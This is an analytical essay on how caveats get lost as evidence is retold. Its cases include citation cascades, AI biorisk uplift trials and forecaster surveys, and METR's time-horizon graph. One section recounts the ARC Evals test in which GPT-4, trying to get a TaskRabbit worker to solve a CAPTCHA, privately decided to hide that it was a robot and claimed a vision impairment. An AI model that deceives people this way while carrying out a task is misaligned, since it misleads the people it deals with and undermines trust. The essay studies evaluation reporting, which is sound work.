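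Leung and colleagues (2017) found that later authors had cited the letter 608 times, compared with a median of 11 times for similar letters. Of the 608 citations, 72.2% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 80.8% left out that the patients were in hospital, so at least 53% did both. According to The Washington Times (2017), citations increased considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* recounts that by 2001 a TIME feature was calling the letter a "landmark study".

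Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring the doctors who prescribed the drugs, but that is harder to establish than the counts. Becker wrote in a *BMJ* editorial that the letter alone was unlikely to have had a profound effect on care. Doctors also got false reassurance from OxyContin's manufacturer, which pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading them about the risk of addiction.

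Even some articles about the misuse of the letter misreport it. CBS News reported four addictions among nearly 40,000 patients "given powerful pain drugs", but only about 12,000 of them had received any. This error makes addiction look less than a third as common as in the letter. Rutgers gives two cases of dependence instead of four. Both outlets were criticising the letter and had no reason to make opioids look safer, so the errors were probably unintentional.

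### How a hypothesis became a fact

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) follows a claim through a whole field, rather than a single letter as Leung and colleagues did. The claim is that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this claim and the 675 citations they used as support.

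He compared ten papers that contained original data. Four supported the claim, but they all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six critical ones received about two each. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, so other researchers weren't simply ignoring people they hadn't heard of.

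Some authors did cite unfavourable data but changed its meaning. One team had found no β amyloid in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited this as confirmation. In another case, researchers suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited them and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage, although nobody had done a new experiment in between.

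Most readers learned of the claim from reviews, which contain no data of their own. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by one research group. The number is so large because chains multiply. If three new articles each cite the same four reviews, and each review cites the same four experiments, those 28 citations create 48 chains from a new article back to the data. If one laboratory ran all four experiments, all 48 chains lead back to that laboratory.

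Following references doesn't always reveal such overlap. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* (2026) describes authors who learn about a study from an intermediate paper and then cite only the original. Their reference lists suggest that each of them read and judged the study independently, but they may all have relied on the same summary.

Greenberg describes the result as an information cascade. It differs from the cascades in the economic models because the contrary evidence in the six neglected papers was public. When he simulated a literature whose authors cited both sides, five of the six became authoritative. He studied only one claim, so we can't tell from his figures how common such distortion is in science generally.

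### What survives ten conversations

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) watched information change as people passed it on, whereas citation studies work backwards from what people wrote. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people and gave the first person in each chain media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person discussed triclosan with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on.

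In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only three of these reached the end, all of them changed. People along the chain added seven new pieces and two survived, so two of the five pieces in the final message were not in the first. Different chains also lost different things. On average, 53% of what one chain's first message contained was missing from another's, and by the tenth person this had risen to 87%.

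Negative statements about triclosan lasted longer than positive ones. People who thought it more dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring parts and stress the harms, and people who thought it less dangerous tended to do the opposite, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' opinions moved a little under halfway towards the tone of what they heard, and their new opinions then influenced what they passed on. In computer simulations, a group's initial leaning, whichever direction it was in, usually became stronger, even when the original message was neutral.

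A risk finding can therefore drift towards alarm in one community and reassurance in another. The triclosan message became more alarming and the opioid letter more reassuring. Unlike the participants in Moussaïd and colleagues' study, a policy analyst can open the original report. But people who cited the 1980 letter could also have checked the original, which was only five sentences long.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

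Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. The centre's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. One of the tests produced what is probably the most famous anecdote in AI evaluation.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes the test step by step. The evaluators told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and that it wanted an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They told it to hire a human to open the account, and gave it a false name, a debit card with $250 on it, and a login for TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed and described each page to it in text.

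The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. Its next step was to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced this step with a sentence noting that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to him. He solved one puzzle and the site displayed a second. He then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, and it told him that it had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle, but the solution had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted it, and the researcher ended the test.

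OpenAI's system card reduced all this to a few lines, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Vice reported it under the headline *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on television and in a New York Times essay, *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024).

| Detail | ARC Evals | System card | Harari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators told GPT-4 to hire a human | Yes | Left out | Left out |
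| They gave it an account, a false name and money | Yes | Left out | Left out |
| A researcher operated the browser | Yes | Left out | Left out |
| A researcher suggested going back to the worker | Yes | Left out | Left out |
| GPT-4 made up the vision impairment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the test ended | The last solution expired | The worker "provides the results" | The worker helped solve the puzzle |

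The evaluators had set out to test whether GPT-4 could replicate on its own, and the system card also reported that it was "ineffective" at this. Harari left this out of his account. The journalist Gary Rivlin also left it out of a book passage, quoted in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, that describes hiring the worker and lying about it as "maybe most frightening". In *ARC Evals new report*, the evaluators wrote that the excerpt had received more attention than they anticipated. They judged it highly unlikely that casual users could get these versions of GPT-4 anywhere near autonomous replication.

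How much the missing details matter depends on the conclusion someone draws. Harari mainly concluded that GPT-4 could work out how things looked to another person and manipulate him. The lie, which GPT-4 thought of without being told to, is some evidence for that. But the shorter versions also strongly suggest that GPT-4 found and hired a human on its own initiative, which is false.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) described for a wide audience the human help that other accounts had left out. But it wrongly attributes the test to OpenAI's researchers, and the magazine had to correct its first description of how humans had guided the model. The essay also suggests that companies publish such stories because frightening accounts make good advertising. This might be true of OpenAI, but the evaluators published the full account that made the story less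 frightening. The essay's correction of the story applies only to a model from 2023, so someone who remembers it as a reason to dismiss later tests of much more capable models would be too reassured.

### One experiment behind many footnotes

The TaskRabbit story lost its caveats in public retellings. A dispute from the same year was about the footnotes of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models will be too dangerous for developers to release in a form that anyone can download and modify, and gave biological weapons as one reason. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the paper's sources on biological risk and argued that they contained hardly any evidence.

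Some of the sources were only background, and others were statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's was the most relevant because the company had compared AI models with the internet and concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work. But it hadn't published the data behind this judgement. One of the two remaining papers was an essay about how models might help attackers, and its author called most of the risks speculative.

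The other paper reported an experiment in which three small groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and discussed ways to obtain them. No comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chatbots told the students anything they wouldn't otherwise have found. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues later made the same criticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025) and put the number of students at 9 to 12.

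The policy paper cited this experiment directly. It also cited the essay and a statement by a biosecurity group, both of which had cited the experiment. All three citations therefore trace back to one experiment with a dozen students.

Several commenters thought 1a3orn's article was unfair, because the policy paper was about future models and explicitly said it was not claiming that existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn admitted having paid too little attention to this, but replied that the paper discussed the dangers of models that might be many years away and then recommended policies to start soon. One commenter, who worked at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, added that researchers in this field often have evidence that they think is too dangerous to publish. He accepted that researchers can misunderstand such evidence, and that keeping it secret makes their mistakes hard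 to catch.

1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations involved, and suggested that it might have wanted studies that would support restrictions on open models. Commenters replied that grantees generally chose their own projects, and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute of a researcher who argued that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.

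By then the same researchers had run a second experiment with a downloadable model, again without a group using only a search engine. One of them, replying to 1a3orn in a personal capacity, agreed that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the results didn't show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the researcher maintained that future models would, because a good model is like a cheap expert tutor who can explain experimental design as well as look things up.

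Both sides seem largely right. The experiments couldn't show how much the models of 2023 helped beyond what the internet already offered, and the first two controlled studies that Peppin and colleagues list found no statistically significant benefit. But the prediction about future models depended on an argument about how much a good tutor helps, not on the experiments. Only tests of better models could settle that argument, and researchers have run such tests since 2025. Readers could have judged the argument more easily if the policy paper had spelled it out instead of attaching a footnote that looked like experimental support.

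Caveats can also disappear from reassuring summaries. Peppin and colleagues summarise four studies in a table whose caption says that every study comparing AI models with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk. But the entry for Anthropic's Claude 3 reads "minor uplift" and adds that its statistical significance is unclear. Someone who read only the caption would draw a firmer conclusion than the table supports.

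### How much five similar estimates are worth

Peppin and colleagues also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation RAND all used the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, for their studies. If Gryphon wrote the tasks or graded the answers in a similar way each time, one flaw could have affected all three studies, even though they look like independent sources. System cards that share a benchmark can overlap in the same way, as may have happened with the 2025 announcements about biological weapons.

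We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose $n$ developers each estimate how much current models help a novice. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. If we set the two equal, we find that the $n$ estimates are worth

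$$m \;=\; \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 3 estimates are worth | 5 estimates are worth | 20 estimates are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

$r$ is the share of the error variance that the estimates have in common. It would be high if, for example, the developers all used the same benchmark and the biggest uncertainty was how relevant that benchmark is to laboratory work. If $r$ is 0.8, five estimates are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that above 1.25.

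Suppose each estimate has a typical error of 10 percentage points. A reader who thinks the five are independent will expect their average to be off by about 4.5 points, but its typical error is about 9.2 points, hardly better than a single estimate's. The reader's confidence interval should be twice as wide. Enke and Zimmermann's participants often made this kind of mistake.

A laboratory trial as precise as one of the five estimates, but with errors unrelated to theirs, would raise the total from about 1.2 to 2.2. Even a trial with twice the error variance would add 0.5, whereas an unlimited number of further system cards would add only 0.06. A funder choosing between a sixth benchmark study and a small trial should therefore usually prefer the trial, unless it costs vastly more.

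The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, because the real figure for system cards is unknown. Readers can estimate it roughly by checking whether the cards share questions, graders, contractors or assumptions about what a high score means. They can also check whether the results differ. The three studies that involved Gryphon Scientific didn't all reach the same conclusion, so their errors probably weren't identical, although the studies also tested different models, which could explain the difference.

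Shared tests also make models easier to compare, because any error that two estimates have in common cancels out when we subtract one from the other. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be if the errors were independent. Five system cards based on one benchmark can therefore give good evidence about which models are more capable, or how fast models are improving, but add little to what the first card showed about how dangerous they are.

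## Biology: from test scores to a trial with novices

Biology has the best record of how published results changed beliefs about AI risk, because researchers asked forecasters for their estimates before and after a large trial. The record begins with an alarming test score in 2025. The trial's results in February 2026 were reassuring, but a reanalysis of its data that November made them less so.

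### A test, a forecast and a headline

In April 2025, SecureBio and researchers from three other institutions published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the virologists who took it, even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialties.

The test is hard even for experts. Each question has four to ten statements, and a correct answer has to identify every true one. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything they liked, but couldn't ask colleagues or AI models. They scored only 22% on average, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Although o3 outscored nearly all of them, the test doesn't show that it could have replaced one in a laboratory, because nobody had to carry out an experiment.

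The news coverage blurred this point. The headline of Andrew Chow's TIME article on the result, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, could easily suggest that the models had done laboratory work. *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents, classed the news as a "credible and plausible risk of harm".

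The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, had meanwhile surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the probability at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if a test in early 2026 showed AI matching a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting questions. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 already matched such a team on these questions.

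In July, TIME combined the two findings under the headline *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. But the experts had predicted a fivefold rise under a condition that most of them thought wouldn't come true until after 2030. Someone who held both median views couldn't have thought the condition more than 20% likely, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Someone needed to ask the experts again once the condition came true.

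They might well have given a different answer. An expert who expects AI to pass the test after 2030 may assume that any model able to pass it would also be far more capable in other ways. If she sees a model pass without those other abilities, she could reasonably decide that the test was easier than she thought and leave her risk estimate unchanged.

A later survey by the same institute suggests that something like this happened. Months after o3 had met the condition, a new panel of 77 forecasters again put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panel included different people and a larger share of superforecasters. The new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything. The estimate may also have stayed low because the panel expected safeguards to work. In the first survey,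 the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also added safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. Developers had started to announce stronger safeguards by the time of the second survey, but their announcements did not make screening a legal requirement.

There is no sign that forecasters as a group came to believe in a fivefold rise. Nobody seems to have measured what officials or newspaper readers believed. Officials and readers were more likely than forecasters to count the same evidence several times, because the two TIME articles, the OECD entry and the claim that today's AI had raised the risk all depended on one test. TIME added that the forecast echoed warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic had also relied partly on virology questions when it decided to add safeguards.

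### What the trial found

Active Site's trial had a comparison group, unlike the chatbot experiment cited in several footnotes in the 2023 dispute. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, its 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked on five laboratory tasks without a teacher. The three core tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't replicate on its own. All the novices could use the internet, and the AI group also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

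Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

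The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant.

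Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 86% chance that AI helped at all. But they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. These 21 results are not independent, because someone who completes a late step must already have completed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can improve the figures for many steps at once.

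The trial looked large enough when the researchers planned it, because they assumed that 18.8% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. The real rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial therefore gave strong evidence against the forecasts made beforehand, but only weak evidence against the idea that AI doubles the success rate. The forecasters had expected 27% of people to succeed with AI and 12% without. In the trial, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without. That result is more than 800,000 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is under the forecasters' figures, mainly because so few people succeeded in either group. But it is only about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the success rate, when we give each assumption the overall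 success rate that suits it best. This is barely stronger than one expert's private evidence in the earlier cascade example.

Participants' opinions of AI also changed between the second week of the trial and the eighth. People who used AI came to think it helped them less, while people who had only the internet became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A person's private evidence about AI can evidently depend a great deal on whether they have tried it for the task in question.

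Novices might have got more out of the models with better training, in which case the trial underestimates what AI can do. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. But people who used the models more or uploaded more photographs were no more successful at growing cells, so the researchers found no simple sign that heavier use would have helped.

### A much larger benefit at the computer

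In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate" than novices who had only the internet. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten had no scientific background and worked through many of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one coding task each.

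The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The difference would matter more at higher scores. If novices already got half the questions right, the same odds ratio would raise their accuracy to 81%, or about 1.6 times as high. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that cites both this study and the trial, repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without noting that the figure is an odds ratio.

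Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On the virology test that o3 had done so well on, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without it and 22% for experts. On the remaining set, a virology design problem, the two groups scored about the same, perhaps because the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and finding it would have been a large part of the models' usefulness. The models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide.

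The study and the trial seem to fit the simple explanation that AI helps people answer questions but not do laboratory work. Earlier studies show a similar pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2025 planning trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. It also lists two small laboratory studies. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. In the other, with ten, the AI group did somewhat better, but the study was too small to show much.

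*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same contrast. But the laboratory trial also included digital work, which participants had to get right before their hands-on work could succeed. Finding out whether AI helped with the digital work required examining the models' answers to participants.

### How 77 forecasters changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its second panel to predict the trial's results before anyone outside the study knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

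| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual rates and the virologists were furthest away. Whether an official should trust virologists less on this subject depends on what she wants to know. The virologists predicted that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters predicted that the rate would double. The virologists' prediction was closer to both the raw result and the researchers' later estimate. In percentage points, though, the superforecasters predicted slightly less uplift than the virologists (8 points, compared with 10). With only 17 virologists, these differences could be partly due to chance, but they suggest that the virologists mainly misjudged how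 well a beginner can do without a teacher, rather than how much AI adds.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered a second one after seeing the trial's results and one another's earlier forecasts. On the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

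This was a fairly modest reaction to a result that had surprised most of them. It makes sense if they saw laboratory skill as only one of the things an attacker needs. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. So five times as much success in the laboratory only slightly more than doubled their estimate of the risk. If 50% succeeded, the estimate rose to 1.3%.

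The forecasters also agreed with one another much more after the second survey. In the first, the middle half of their estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues attribute the later convergence to the trial's results and to people seeing each other's forecasts, but the survey can't show how much each contributed. In the Zurich experiment, seeing other people's estimates was enough to reduce the spread, while the group's error barely changed. The spread may also have narrowed because the 12 people who dropped out held unusual views. Nine people raised their estimates even though the trial was reassuring, so some of them were probably responding to the other forecasts or to newer AI models.

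The institute could have separated these causes by randomly assigning panel members to see only the results, only the other forecasts, or both.

Finding out whether the convergence made the panel more accurate would be even harder. If 2028 passes without a large outbreak, that will favour an estimate of 0.2% over one of 0.3% by only 1.001 to 1. The panel's forecasts for another trial are easier to check. The median forecast for a repeat in 2026 with newer models was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. For 2030 the median was 11%.

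The range from 6% to 7.5% shows how much the forecasters differed, not how uncertain each of them was, and it is far too narrow to serve as a margin of error. In a repeat of the same size, with 77 people in the AI group, four successes would give 5.2%, five would give 6.5%, and six would give 7.8%, so only one possible result falls inside the range. If the true success rate were 7%, exactly five people would succeed only about 18% of the time, and anything from two to ten successes would be unsurprising.

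### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The trial's result has two main possible explanations. The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and find hard to put into words. If so, better chatbots may not matter much for some time. Or the models of mid-2025 may have given poor advice, a barrier that could disappear with the next few models.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that some readers took the result as confirmation that practical skill was the barrier, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The three and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the cloning task. Before participants did anything by hand, they had to choose materials and a method, which was essentially a computer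 exercise.

| AI group in the cloning task | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Participants with workable choices | 56 | 29 |
| Participants who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate given workable choices | 21% | 41% |

The original analysis counted people as having chosen correctly if the right materials were among those they requested. According to the notebooks, many people then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 used the wrong materials, and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. Just over half of the 60 therefore could not have succeeded on that attempt, regardless of manual skill.

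The models often misled the novices. Rodriguez and colleagues found several serious errors in the mid-2025 models' advice that 2026 models avoid. The older models also gave worse answers to badly written questions. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

But 17 of the 29 people who made workable choices still failed. Something else stopped them, and lack of practical skill is an obvious candidate. The group's 41% success rate may also overstate how well the others would have done with the same choices, because people who choose well are probably more careful in general. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, people with the wrong materials might have failed anyway.

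The internet group had no AI advice to mislead it, yet its success rate in cloning was only 18%, close to the AI group's 16%. Hong and colleagues also found that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. So choosing the right materials was evidently hard for novices in general. The models' errors mostly explain why AI failed to help with a step where it should have been useful, but they don't show that people with AI would have done better without it.

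SecureBio had made a broader case against the reassuring view nine days earlier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They point out that American universities award more than 130,000 biology degrees a year, and that thousands of students, including some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer living things. They believe the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

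Degrees and competitions are weak evidence about what someone could do alone, since students have teachers and choose subjects that suit them. The trial is more relevant, and it partly supports each side. More than half of the novices grew cells without a teacher or AI, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one in 17 finished all three core tasks, which is evidence against the idea that basic skills are the only obstacle. The novices seem to have learned simple manual skills fairly quickly but still found it difficult to choose an approach and work out what had gone wrong. Better models might help with both, though it is much less certain that a novice would recognise what to ask.

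The virology test, the computer-based study, the reanalysis and the essay all point towards greater risk, but they aren't four independent pieces of evidence, because SecureBio took part in all of them. That doesn't make any of them wrong, and the reanalysis used records from someone else's trial. The reassuring evidence has a similar limit, since most of it comes from a single trial.

### What the trial displaced, and for how long

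Without the trial, forecasters would probably have kept believing that mid-2025 models more than doubled a novice's chances. Publishing the results therefore almost certainly made their beliefs about those models more accurate, even though some readers' explanation of the results was too simple.

The effect of publication on beliefs about newer models is less clear. After seeing the result, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. Before seeing it, the panel had expected 27% in 2025 and presumably at least as much in 2026. Publication would have made the median forecast less accurate only if the true rate in 2026 were above about 17%, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts and more than three times the rate in the trial.

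The reanalysis allows a rough estimate of how much one improvement could raise the success rate. If better models had led all 60 people to workable choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded at cloning, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Four of the 12 people who did succeed went on to finish all the core tasks. If a third of the 25 had done the same, the overall rate would have been about 11%, which is above the range in which half the forecasts fell but well below 17%. This estimate may overstate cloning success, since the extra people might have been less skilled, but it leaves out any help that 2026 models could give with the other tasks. The panel's new forecast was probably somewhat too low, but still better than its old one.

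The explanation in terms of practical skill lasted longer than it should have. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February and Rodriguez and colleagues on 6 November, so for more than eight months, people who read that 56 of 60 participants had chosen correctly could reasonably conclude that poor practical skill was to blame. Anyone who gave up a well-founded suspicion of bad advice because of that figure reasoned correctly, but the figure was misleading.

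But the original paper did include some evidence of bad advice. It reported that the models "frequently generated incorrect sequences and reagents" and that the AI group had trouble getting accurate answers. It also warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Specialists who read it carefully had good reason to consider both explanations, and some did. The forecasters still expected AI to help novices more over time, although only slightly more by 2026.

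Later researchers also repeated more of the trial's caveats than doctors had repeated from the 1980 opioid letter. In July, *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, mentioned the low success rates, the weak statistical power and the signs of benefit on individual steps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* noted both the lack of a significant main result and the modest benefit on intermediate steps. So the trial doesn't seem to have stopped specialists from considering other explanations. People who heard only that AI hadn't helped are the most likely to have stopped considering them, but nobody has surveyed this group.

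Researchers outside the original team found the error because, unlike the experts in a cascade, they could examine the evidence behind the verdict. The conversations and notebooks showed that readers would have misinterpreted one number in the original analysis.

### Waiting for a second trial

Only a new trial can show how much the 2026 models help novices in a laboratory. Active Site has said it is committed to repeating its study, but nobody appears to have published a repeat by early December 2026.

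Practical obstacles could explain why no second trial has been published, even if no funder decided against one because the first seemed to settle the question. Luca Righetti, one of the first trial's two senior authors, writes in his post for METR that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He thinks the shortage of people who can run such a study is a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial's results also came out six months after its last session, so researchers could have started a second one this summer and still have nothing to publish.

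Righetti wants a trial about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. He also warns that trials may underestimate what people can do with AI outside a study. He recommends that companies prepare safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

A repeat that copied the first trial too closely could be falsely reassuring. If 6% of novices now finish the core tasks without AI and 12% would finish with it, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Another trial with 77 in each group would probably miss it, and readers would have two results of "no significant uplift" even though AI had doubled the success rate. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues recommend, would reveal more for the same money, especially if the researchers chose that measure in advance.

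Developers are beginning to run laboratory trials. The AI company Reflection wrote in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, that its own trials were at an early stage. In the meantime, it had given a few novices five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, using either its Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded from the small sample and one extreme result that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But a small sample makes the result too uncertain to be reassuring. And because the trial compared one model with another, the difference between its groups couldn't show how much either model adds to an ordinary internet search.

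## Software autonomy: METR's time-horizon graph

METR can test a new model on software tasks in a few weeks, much faster than anyone can run a laboratory trial with novices. Since March 2025 it has added the results to a graph that is now probably the best-known evaluation in AI. The graph plots models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

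METR introduced the graph in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People use the graph to judge how soon AI could carry out long projects alone, including research that makes AI more capable.

### From timed tasks to a trend

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time. The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has about 230 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times and passes or fails each time.

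METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the time a task takes a human, the model's probability of success is

$$p \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

which means that the odds of success are $(h/t)^{\beta}$. The fit determines two numbers for each model: $h$, the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model gets these results:

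| Time the task takes a human | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 16 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

When a task gets four times as long, the odds of success fall by a factor of four, so $\beta$ is 1. The curve crosses 50% at two hours and 80% at half an hour, so those are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons. Real results never fit a curve exactly, so METR picks the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through the leading models. If the best horizon goes from one hour to eight in 21 months, it has doubled three times, or once every seven months.

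### How uncertain each point is

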